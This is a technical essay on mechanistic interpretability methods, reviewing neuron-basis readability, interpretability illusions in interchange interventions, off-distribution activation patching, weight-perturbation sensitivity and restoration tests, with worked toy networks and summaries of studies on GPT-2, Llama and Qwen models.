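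*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata interprets the cat-and-car neuron, for example, as a detector of V-shaped outlines. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

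Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that this defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The definition is certainly loose, since Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, in a passage quoted on the blog thezvi. Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, and regards the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

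Some examples are harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr". An analyst who was just stretching a label would have been unlikely to find that.

We can partly avoid the argument over definitions by testing whether a description of a neuron predicts what it does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used a short description of each neuron to simulate its strong activations and replaced the real values with the simulated ones, which recovered 73% of the restorable damage caused by ablating the neuron. They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes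 from the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. They accept that some neurons are mixed.

It also helps to look at what a neuron adds to the output, not just when it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

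That finding is relevant to another of Nanda's worries, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even if we understand part of what each neuron does, its role in combination with others may be quite different. We could then read individual neurons without fully understanding the computation.

### From readable neurons to causal ones

Arora, Wu and colleagues give more direct evidence that the neuron axes matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects, as in "the parents are". They tested each set by replacing all the other units with their average values, and also by replacing the set itself.

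Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. They used the neurons' values directly after the nonlinearity in the model's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. When they instead used the blocks' outputs, which are linear mixtures of the same neurons, the circuits were about 100 times larger. They suggest that the neurons do better because the nonlinearity gives their axes a special status.

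This is good evidence that these axes are better than the output axes for finding small circuits, but it doesn't show that they are the best, because the mixing step also changes the number of units. A cleaner comparison would rotate the neuron activations themselves and look for circuits along the new axes. Any special status these axes have does not carry over to the running sum of block outputs that a transformer keeps between blocks, because no nonlinear function acts on the entries of that sum one at a time. This is one reason methods that search over rotations, such as distributed alignment search, remain useful there.

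Arora and colleagues also changed neurons' values directly. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they grouped 23 neurons by their descriptions and multiplied each group's activity by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their descriptions, while scaling the "state" group did not change it. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

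These neurons therefore help cause the answer, and the specific changes suggest what they contribute. An interchange test would instead replace the Texas group's values with those it takes on a question about a city in California, and check whether the model answered "Sacramento".

Even readable neurons may not be the right coordinates for such a test. For example, a network with two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x) and n = ReLU(−x), and output y = p − n computes y = x. Each neuron has an obvious meaning, since p is active when x is positive and n when x is negative, and the nonlinearity acts on each separately. But swapping one neuron fails, as it does in the AND network of Geiger and colleagues. If the receiver has x = −1 and the donor has x = +1, swapping p alone gives an output of 0, while swapping the projection onto the direction (1, −1) in activation space gives +1, the donor's output.

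This network computes through its neurons, but the coordinate that carries x is the difference between their values. A readable neuron is a good first candidate for a causal coordinate, but the researcher still has to set its value and compare the effect with that of intervening along other directions.

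## Third disagreement: do interventions reveal the effect or create it?

Interventionists replace a coordinate's value with its value from another run to learn what the coordinate does in ordinary runs. But the replacement can produce the other run's answer through a pathway that the network never uses in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

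### A swap that works through two unused units

Their simplest example is a linear network with three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The output equals the input x, and only h3 carries x to the output. The unit h1 also copies x, but its readout weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

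Let the receiver's input be 1 and the donor's 5.

| Value swapped | Hidden activity after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| projection onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses a direction in activation space that leaves out h3 altogether, yet the network gives the donor's answer. The receiver's projection onto this direction is 1/√2 and the donor's is 5/√2. Replacing one with the other adds 2 to both h1 and h2. The change in h1 does nothing, but the change in h2 adds 4 to the output. For a receiver x and a donor x′, the patched activity is

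((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′, so the trick works for every pair of inputs.

The swap reads the difference between the inputs from h1 and writes it into h2. The parasite features of Sutter, Yao and colleagues worked similarly, except that they wrote into a coordinate the model used. If the direction makes an angle α with the h1 axis, the swap changes h2 by the difference in h1 times cos α·sin α. This change is largest at 45°, where h2 receives half the difference and the readout weight of 2 doubles it to the full difference.

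### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences where the model must name Mary rather than John. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

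They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the name's position among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream (the running sum of block outputs) after layer 8. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
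|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| all of the MLP's activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| all of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect vanished without its component in those dimensions. Swapping the whole block's activity made the right answer slightly more likely, although this carries over everything the block knows about the name's position. The residual-stream direction held up in both comparisons. (No part of the residual stream is completely disconnected, so in that case they removed the part that the three main copying heads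 ignore.)

Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and places and a new template. Geiger, Harding and Icard want a good explanation to succeed on new inputs, and this direction does, so their requirement doesn't rule it out.

The most informative control used an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in the random block, calculated how the swap changed that block's output, and added this change to the real block's output. This removed more of the model's preference than the original swap did. A random block has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come largely from the block's position in the network. Information about the names flows into the block, and its output weights can push the residual stream in almost any direction. The researchers expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie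 between two parts of a network that exchange a signal.

### The reply from the developers of the search

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and they believe these directions reflect how networks actually spread information over many units.

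Their main argument applies the disconnected-part test to h3, the unit everyone agrees is genuine. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the readout, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, intervening along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so h3 counts as illusory under the test.

This calculation depends on the length of the remaining part. If we stretch it to unit length, it becomes the readout direction (0, 2, 1)/√5, and a swap along it gives the full answer of 5. The remaining part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also becomes the readout direction when stretched, so both directions pass the test. Without the stretching, (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3. Either way, the test doesn't single out h3. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one, so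 removing the disconnected part doesn't automatically leave the one direction that matters.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network has more than one correct description. We can write it as

y = x − x + x,

where the projection onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 supplies the first x, the projection onto (−1, 1, 0)/√2 cancels it, and h3 supplies the last. Either the first projection or h3 can then count as carrying the input. They accept that causal abstraction can't always choose between such descriptions.

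Makelov and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They give a rotation of the hidden activity after which the network has activity (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and readout weights (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first new coordinate, which lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2, looks like the genuine carrier, while the second looks disconnected and the third looks dormant. As in the previous section, the network is linear, so its function does not make any one set of axes the right one.

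The two sides also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues read a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model gets 91.6% of the answers right. They object that the preference measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, if the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure records a drop of about 50%.

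Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts contribute to the answer, so changing one of them rarely changes it. The results in the reply support this. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including the two that earlier work had identified as writing the name's position. A low score for a single part is therefore weak evidence that the part has no role.

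Wu and colleagues have a better case against another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. They tested only whether the model returns the donor's answer, and many directions could produce that result without revealing how the model recalls facts.

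### Two meanings of "the variable the model uses"

For Makelov and colleagues, a model uses a variable if that variable carries information to the output in ordinary runs. The coordinate has to vary with the input, and later parts of the model have to respond to that same variation. A direction doesn't qualify if one part of it varies with the input and a different part affects the output. They also assume that attention heads and MLP blocks are meaningful units, so an analyst shouldn't freely mix their activity to create new coordinates.

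Wu and colleagues ask whether an algorithm's variable aligns with a coordinate so that intervening on one predicts the result of intervening on the other. Several coordinates can meet this standard at once. On this view, if a swap activates a normally silent direction, that is a finding about the network, not a reason to discard the result.

The toy network cannot settle this, because both descriptions of it are correct. We could likewise say that the MLP in GPT-2 contains two signals about the name's position that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the "true" explanation that rules out this description. But they think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in one block after another, and the random-weight control is a good reason to agree. If the search succeeds equally well in a block that has learned nothing, its success in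 a trained block is not evidence of what that block learned.

Later studies have added safeguards. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) restricts its search to linear subspaces, since unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm. It also counts only how much a learned subspace outperforms random subspaces and cruder swaps. This is sensible, but a random subspace is easier to beat than the best direction the same search can find in a random block.

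### Most swaps of coordinates can leave the natural range

The state (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution, because natural states of the three-unit network all have the form (x, 0, x). In work that first appeared in November 2025, Grant and colleagues prove that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

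Their general theorem is that every swap stays within the natural states only if the coordinates vary independently, so that any combination of individually natural values is natural. Otherwise, we could swap in one coordinate at a time until we reached a combination that never occurs. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. For any other convex shape, the theorem guarantees that some swap will land outside it, but not that most swaps will.

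Grant and colleagues then measured the departure for three common methods in language models:

- adding the average difference in activity between two conditions
- replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- swapping coordinates found by a version of distributed alignment search

They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far we would have to move one cloud of points to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activity was further from natural activity than two samples of natural activity were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the findings of such studies wrong.

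In the three-unit network, even the genuine swap of h3 produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), which differs from the donor's natural state (5, 0, 5) only in h1, which the readout ignores. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless to a layer's overall computation if the layer's weights cancel it out. By that standard (3, 2, 1) is harmless too, because its differences from (5, 0, 5) change the output by 0, +4 and −4, which add up to zero.

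However, they add that such a departure can still undermine claims about individual units. After the swap of h3, h3 supplies all of the output, as usual. But in the state (3, 2, 1), h2 supplies 4 of the 5, although it supplies nothing in any natural run. Whether a departure matters therefore depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### An intervention that wakes a silent neuron

Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which an unnatural state misleads more seriously. It has four inputs and three ReLU neurons:

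n1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
n2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
n3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network chooses class A if the neurons' sum is positive. To turn class B into class A, we add the difference between the two classes' average states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | n1 | n2 | n3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
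| class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both class B states now count as class A, as we would expect if the difference captured what distinguishes the classes. But the first changes class only because n3 fires, and n3 does not fire in any natural state.

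Grant and colleagues find that the effect disappears when they move the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural class A states. They take this as confirmation that the departure caused the effect. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a mixture of natural states need not be natural. The nearest point here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A states, and the network gives it a sum of 0, so it isn't in class A.

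Activating n3 can also have effects that the original test misses. Grant and colleagues add a layer with a third class, C, that depends on n3 and on a signal from the context. After the intervention on (0, 0, 1, 0), the network chooses C once the context signal exceeds 0.75, whereas in natural runs the threshold is at least 1.25. Someone who tested only weak context signals would see the predicted answer every time and miss the change.

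### Training swaps to stay closer to natural activity

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the loss that distributed alignment search minimises. When a swap is meant to produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w, they average natural states with those values and penalise the resulting state's distance from that average.

In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions the search had identified reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 with the usual loss to 0.007. Accuracy was 0.997 with the usual loss and 0.9988 with the penalty.

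They also fitted the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 such searches, smaller distances went with higher accuracy on the new classes, and a linear fit on distance explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This is a practical reason to keep interventions natural, though the evidence so far comes only from a synthetic task.

Keeping states natural does not guarantee finding the right coordinate. In the three-unit network, the target for a donor of 5 is (5, 0, 5). Swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches it exactly, while swapping h3 misses it by 4 and swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 misses it by about 4.9. A penalty on the whole state would rightly rule out (1, 1, 0)/√2, which uses h2, but it would also rank (1, 0, 1)/√2, which includes the disconnected h1, above h3 alone. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure from natural states does not rule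 out activating a silent pathway.

### Neuroscientists face the same choice

Experiments on brains usually disturb activity much less precisely. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) compares the problem to that of a Martian who wants to understand a clock and can move any of its atoms. The Martian would learn little by moving atoms at random, and more by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps its atoms in their usual positions relative to one another.

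The cogwheel's shape corresponds to what they call the intrinsic manifold, the set of activity patterns that the neurons actually produce during a task. They recommend moving activity from one point on this manifold to another. If the behaviour changes as it normally would with that change in activity, the neurons contain something that controls it, and the next step is to try a smaller group. If the behaviour doesn't change, either the activity merely accompanies it or controlling it requires other neurons as well.

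A lack of effect means much less if the perturbation pushed the activity off the manifold, because the area may be irrelevant or the experiment may have driven it in a way that the rest of the brain can't use. Jazayeri and Afraz place Li and colleagues' one-sided silencing of the mouse premotor area in this category.

They are more optimistic about an unnatural perturbation that changes behaviour in a specific way. They think it may reveal even more than a natural one, because it suggests that the directions in which the activity left the manifold are irrelevant. The three-unit network is a counterexample. The swap to (3, 2, 1) changes the output exactly as predicted, but it moves the activity away from the natural states partly along h2, and h2 produces the change in output.

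Jazayeri and Afraz recognise that unnatural stimulation can mislead. When researchers stimulated single cone cells in the human eye, people saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never experienced before. Researchers who began studying colour vision with such experiments might have missed its central principle, that colour depends on comparing three types of cone. Jazayeri and Afraz also accept that no perturbation can be natural in every respect. Activity that is normal for one group of neurons is still abnormal in combination with the rest of the brain, just as h3 = 5 is an ordinary value on its own but unnatural when h1 is 1.

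### A real effect with the wrong label

Even if a swap acts through a coordinate that the model really uses, the researcher can be wrong about what the coordinate represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports such a case in three language models judging whether sums were correct. Distributed alignment search found a subspace for "arithmetic truth", and intervening on it could correct the models' wrong judgements.

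On new examples, however, a probe on the subspace could predict the model's own answer perfectly but the true answer no better than chance. The subspace therefore seems to encode the answer the model is about to give, whether or not it is right. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their accuracy improved, but the improvement did not come through this subspace.

The search could confuse a coordinate that stands for the truth with one that stands only for the model's verdict. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 7 + 5 = 13. A swap that turns "correct" into "incorrect" would make its answer true in either case. A better test uses a donor that is also a false sum the model accepts, and swaps its coordinate into a run on a correct sum. The model should then reject the correct sum if the coordinate stands for truth, but continue to accept it if the coordinate stands for the verdict.

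The opposite case also occurs. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe could recover the truth perfectly from a model's activity, even though the model never answered truthfully when the prompt came from a "rival" context. Small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, so any increase in the rate of truthful answers was below 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Since the rate was already zero, the experiment could not have detected a push that made the model less truthful.

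### Whether weight perturbations share the problem

Measures of sensitivity are no safer when we change weights instead of overwriting activity, even though the network then computes every value itself. The three-unit network is an example. For each unit, the table gives the size of the output's derivative with respect to the unit's weights when x is 1 or −1, and the output after we delete the unit's incoming weight.

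| Unit | Sensitivity to incoming weight | Sensitivity to readout weight | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (disconnected) | 0 | 1 | x |
| h2 (dormant) | 2 | 0 | x |
| h3 (carries x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is most sensitive to the incoming weight of h2, a unit that does nothing in the intact network, because a small increase in this weight would start to carry x through h2, just as the swap did. The readout weight of h1 also looks as important as that of h3. Sensitivity measures how changing a weight would affect the output, even when the change opens a route the network doesn't use.

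Edits to weights can open such routes deliberately. Changing h1's readout weight from 0 to −2 reverses every answer while leaving all the hidden activity natural. Makelov and colleagues found a close counterpart in GPT-2 XL when they studied ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by adding a matrix abᵀ to an MLP block's output weights W. The two interventions change the block's output by

(b·h)a for the edit, and (v·h_d − v·h_r)·Wv for a swap along v.

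A swap and a ROME edit both read one projection of the activity and write along one direction. A swap is too weak to match a ROME edit because v must have unit length. But when Makelov and colleagues let v have any length and set the donor's activity to zero, they could closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part of v, the imitation's success score (maximum 1) fell below 0.001.

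An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant route in a block that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that successful edits are weak evidence of where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in the edit itself, since its purpose is to change the model.

Deletion does better in the three-unit network, where it singles out h3. It can't strengthen a connection that was zero, but it can expose signals that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give the example

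y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4,

where h1 and h2 are always equal and the decision depends on the sign of y. The state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. If we delete h2's weight, it gives +2, so the decision flips even though h1 and h2 together had no influence on it. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation does occur, as in the neurons Rushing and Nanda found that offset part of an earlier head's effect.

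Recurrent networks add a further difficulty, because a deletion changes the activity at one step and the network computes the next step from that altered activity. Small changes can build up until the network reaches states it never visited during training. This may have caused some of the harm from deleting T_C→R in Dräger's copying network.

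## Which experiments lead from an asymmetry to a causal claim

Deleting a coordinate can hide its role if a backup takes over, and swapping its value can change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. No single experiment avoids every such error, but a series can rule out the rival explanations. It makes sense to start with the easiest experiments, because they may show that the asymmetry has a mundane explanation.

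| Experiment | Rival explanation it removes | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized changes with suitable random controls | The harmful change was just bigger, or any realistic change would do harm | The network is more sensitive to this change than to others like it |
| Overlap with activity and readout | The harmless change missed everything the network uses on these inputs | The changed weights pass on something that can reach the output |
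| Joint ablation | A backup hid the part's contribution | The network relies on the part or its backup |
| Value swap | The part is necessary but carries no information about the input | The coordinate's value can determine the output |
| Selective impairment | The change harmed the network in general | The part serves one function in particular |
| Restoration test | The weights and the coordinate both matter, but separately | The damage to the weights can do its harm through this coordinate |

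### Equal changes and fair controls

If one change harms a network and another doesn't, we can scale both to the same size and compare them with random changes of that size. Choosing the random changes is hard, as work on GPT-2 small shows.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) shifted the model's residual-stream activity on one text by increasing amounts, either towards its activity on an unrelated text or towards random activity with the same mean and covariance as real activity. Smaller shifts were enough to change the predictions when the target was real. Heimersheim suggested that the model suppresses noise but reacts to changes concentrated in a few of its own features.

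In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee and Heimersheim (2024) corrected a flaw in both kinds of push. A push from x towards a target t has the direction t − x, so it removes some of the original activity as well as adding something new. They instead used the difference between two other activities, t1 − t2. The real and random versions then had almost the same effect, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its result.

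The covariance of the random directions also affects the comparison. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If the output responded to only ten of them, a direction chosen uniformly at random would have, on average, 1.3% of its squared length in those ten. Almost any direction in which real activations vary would look unusually important by comparison. Lee and Heimersheim found that this explained much of an earlier puzzle about sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction errors change GPT-2's predictions far more than uniformly random errors of the same size. In many cases, the reconstruction errors change predictions about as much as random errors with the covariance of real activations.

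*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses a stricter control. Its candidate directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The control directions are average differences between randomly paired texts, so they lack only the shared concept. The study rotates the activity until later activity changes by a set amount, and asks whether mixing two directions is less effective than using either alone. Let u and v be the movements along the two directions, each measured as a fraction of what that direction needs by itself. The study fits the curve

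|u|^p + |v|^p = 1.

If p is 2, only the total size of the movement matters. If p is larger, mixtures have to go further, as expected if the network treats the pure directions as special. The average p was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.05 for the random pairs. At 2.42, an even mixture has to go only about 6% further than at 2, so the extra sensitivity to pure directions is consistent but modest. When the researchers searched for directions with a high p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p can suggest candidate features but can't confirm them.

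### Why equal size may not mean equal effect

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes in the length of an activity vector h with changes in its direction. They multiplied h by α or rotated it by an angle θ towards a random perpendicular direction, and chose α and θ so that both moved h by the same distance δ:

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖,  cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²).

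For example, if h has length 20 and δ is 5, they multiply it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotate it by 14.4°.

In the language model Pythia-410M, with δ = 5, rotation raised the prediction loss by 3.76 and rescaling raised it by 0.70. But on a test of choosing between sentences with correct and incorrect verb agreement, rotation lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 87.9%, while rescaling lowered it to 69.1%. Which change does more damage therefore depends on how we measure damage, and also on the model. In TinyLlama, small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did.

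Rotating and rescaling the activity change it by equal amounts only where the researchers intervene. Vardhan and Teja intervened in eight successive layers, and by the final layer the rotated activity was a distance of 123.8 from the original, while the rescaled activity was 38.9 away.

Matching the size of the changes at the end as well as at the start would still not be enough. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two changes can have the same size both when they enter a stretch of layers and when they leave it, yet affect the output differently. Suppose a change enters as (1, 0) and leaves as either (1, 1) or (1, −1). Both final changes have length 1.41, but a readout with weights (1, 1) turns the first into an output change of 2 and the second into 0.

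Experiments on the language model Qwen3-32B found large differences of this kind. They used 72 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly until someone reworded them. Moving the activity at the last position halfway back to its value for the original wording corrected 51.4% of the answers. Random changes of the same length corrected 2.78%, and random changes at right angles to the helpful direction corrected 1.56%. The helpful change has a built-in advantage, since no other change of that length brings the activity as close to its original value. Still, the result rules out the size of the change alone as the explanation.

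### Overlap with activity and readout

Deleting a connection can affect the output only if activity passes through that connection and its effect then reaches the readout. Both are measurable. If a deletion changes a recurrent network's weight matrix by ΔW, it changes the neurons' total input at the next step by ΔW·h. The overlap with the activity is

a = ‖ΔW·h‖ / (‖ΔW‖·‖h‖),

averaged over the states that the network visits. If δh is the resulting change in hidden activity, its overlap with the readout is

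ρ = ‖W_out·δh‖ / (‖W_out‖·‖δh‖).

*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* uses the same ratio for ordinary activity, pooled over many trials and time steps. Pooling matters too, because a change that the readout ignores now may affect the output later. This is a particular risk in the oblique networks of Schuessler and colleagues, where the largest activity and the readout lie in different directions.

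In the two-pattern network from the test case, the deleted coupling runs from v to u. If v is always 0, then a is 0 and the coupling transmits nothing. If v is active but the readout uses only v, then a is positive and ρ is 0, because the deletion changes only u. The deletion leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but the value of a distinguishes them.

When ρ is low, a small fraction of a very large change can still matter, so it helps to report ‖W_out·δh‖ as well as the ratio. Krause and colleagues give a related reason to measure changes in hidden activity as well as the final error. A slight change early in a run can send the activity towards the wrong endpoint, so the final error is a poor measure of how much a connection does at any one step.

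### Finding backups before swapping values

Joint ablation should come before value swaps because it can show which parts to swap together. In the sign network, for example, a researcher who had deleted both a1 and a2 and seen the network fail would have had a reason to swap h1 and h2 as a pair.

A successful swap also needs controls, since the new value may carry something simpler than what was hypothesized. In a later experiment, Hu, Wang and colleagues looked at 37 cases where rewording a question had made Qwen3-32B choose the wrong answer. They measured the difference in one attention component's output between the original and reworded questions, then added it back. This correction worked in 16 of the 37 cases.

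The successful directions did more than promote the correct letter, such as B. Equally large differences from other questions with the same correct letter worked in only 10 of 148 attempts, and random directions worked in none of 148. However, each successful direction came from the original wording of the question it was used on, so the experiment did not find a single coordinate that works for all questions.

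### Harming one function and sparing another

A part that passes these tests may still contribute to everything the network does. Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, distinguish weights that merely participate in a computation from weights that implement one identifiable component of it. In their example of a network that processes moving objects, deleting the weights that implement motion estimation should impair motion estimation but leave object identification largely intact. The same weights should also still implement motion estimation when the scene changes.

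A deletion might harm only motion estimation because that task is harder and a general loss of precision affects it first. We can rule this out with another deletion that harms object identification but spares motion estimation.

Vardhan and Teja report this kind of double dissociation for rotation and rescaling, but the difference between their measures weakens the case. The loss depends on the probability of every word, while the agreement test depends only on which of two nearly identical sentences is more probable. Rotation could lower both sentences' probabilities by similar amounts without changing which is higher.

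Even when each of two weight perturbations impairs one function and spares the other, the results identify the weights each function depends on, but not the coordinate that carries its information. Suppose a network computes y1 = g1·x and y2 = g2·x. Deleting g1 destroys only y1 and deleting g2 destroys only y2, but x carries the information for both.

### The restoration test

Some experiments show which weights a function depends on, and others show which coordinates can change the output. Neither kind shows that the weights matter *because* they set those coordinates. The restoration test checks for this link by damaging the weights and then restoring only the coordinate.

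It can be hard to predict from which weights are removed which part of the model will fail. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest incoming weights. This left all 26 attention heads in the known circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. One of the heads that normally copy the right name gave 5% of its attention to that name and 65% to the wrong one.

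Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the missing neurons supplied information that the heads need to find the right name. (They also attribute this to the removal of the largest neurons, which contradicts their description of the method.) A restoration test could check the suggestion by leaving the neurons out and restoring only that information.

The test has four steps:

1. Run the intact network on an input and record the coordinate's value.
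2. Damage the weights, run the network on the same input and measure the loss.
3. Run the damaged network again, but set the coordinate to its recorded value and let everything after it proceed with the damaged weights.
4. Measure how much of the lost performance returns.

If the coordinate is the projection onto a unit vector v in activation space, step 3 replaces the damaged activity h_d with

h_d + (v·h_c − v·h_d)v,

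where h_c is the activity of the intact network. The restored share is

(damaged loss − restored loss) / (damaged loss − clean loss).

Suppose the loss is 0.10 in the intact network, 0.90 after the damage and 0.20 after we restore the coordinate. Restoring it removes a share of (0.90 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.875 of the loss that the damage added. If restoring a control coordinate in the same layer only lowers the loss to 0.85, its share is 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. The repair therefore depends on which coordinate we restore, not just on making the activity slightly more normal.

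Researchers have used similar tests. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) describes running two models with different weights on the same input and copying activity from one to the other. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from Goat-7B, a fine-tuned Llama-7B, into Llama-7B was enough to raise it to Goat-7B's performance at tracking entities in a text. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this method from ordinary activation patching, which keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

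Vardhan and Teja damaged the activity instead of the weights, but calculated the same share. Rotating the activity raised the loss from 4.107 to 7.715. Putting back the intact outputs of the attention blocks lowered it to 6.690, a restored share of 28.4%. After rescaling, the same repair restored 15.2%, so most of the damage in both cases must involve something this repair does not reach.

### Restoring weights is a different test

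We could also restore some of the damaged weights, which tests where the damage lies but not which coordinate passes on its effects. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) did this for an image classifier after pruning 70% of its weights. Zhang found a circuit for each image class in the intact model and, after pruning, restored some of the weights pruned from that circuit. This undid most of the damage to that class.

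The controls make the result convincing. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random parts helped far less. It also helped far less to restore weights outside the circuit that were in the same layers and that the pruning method had rated about as important.

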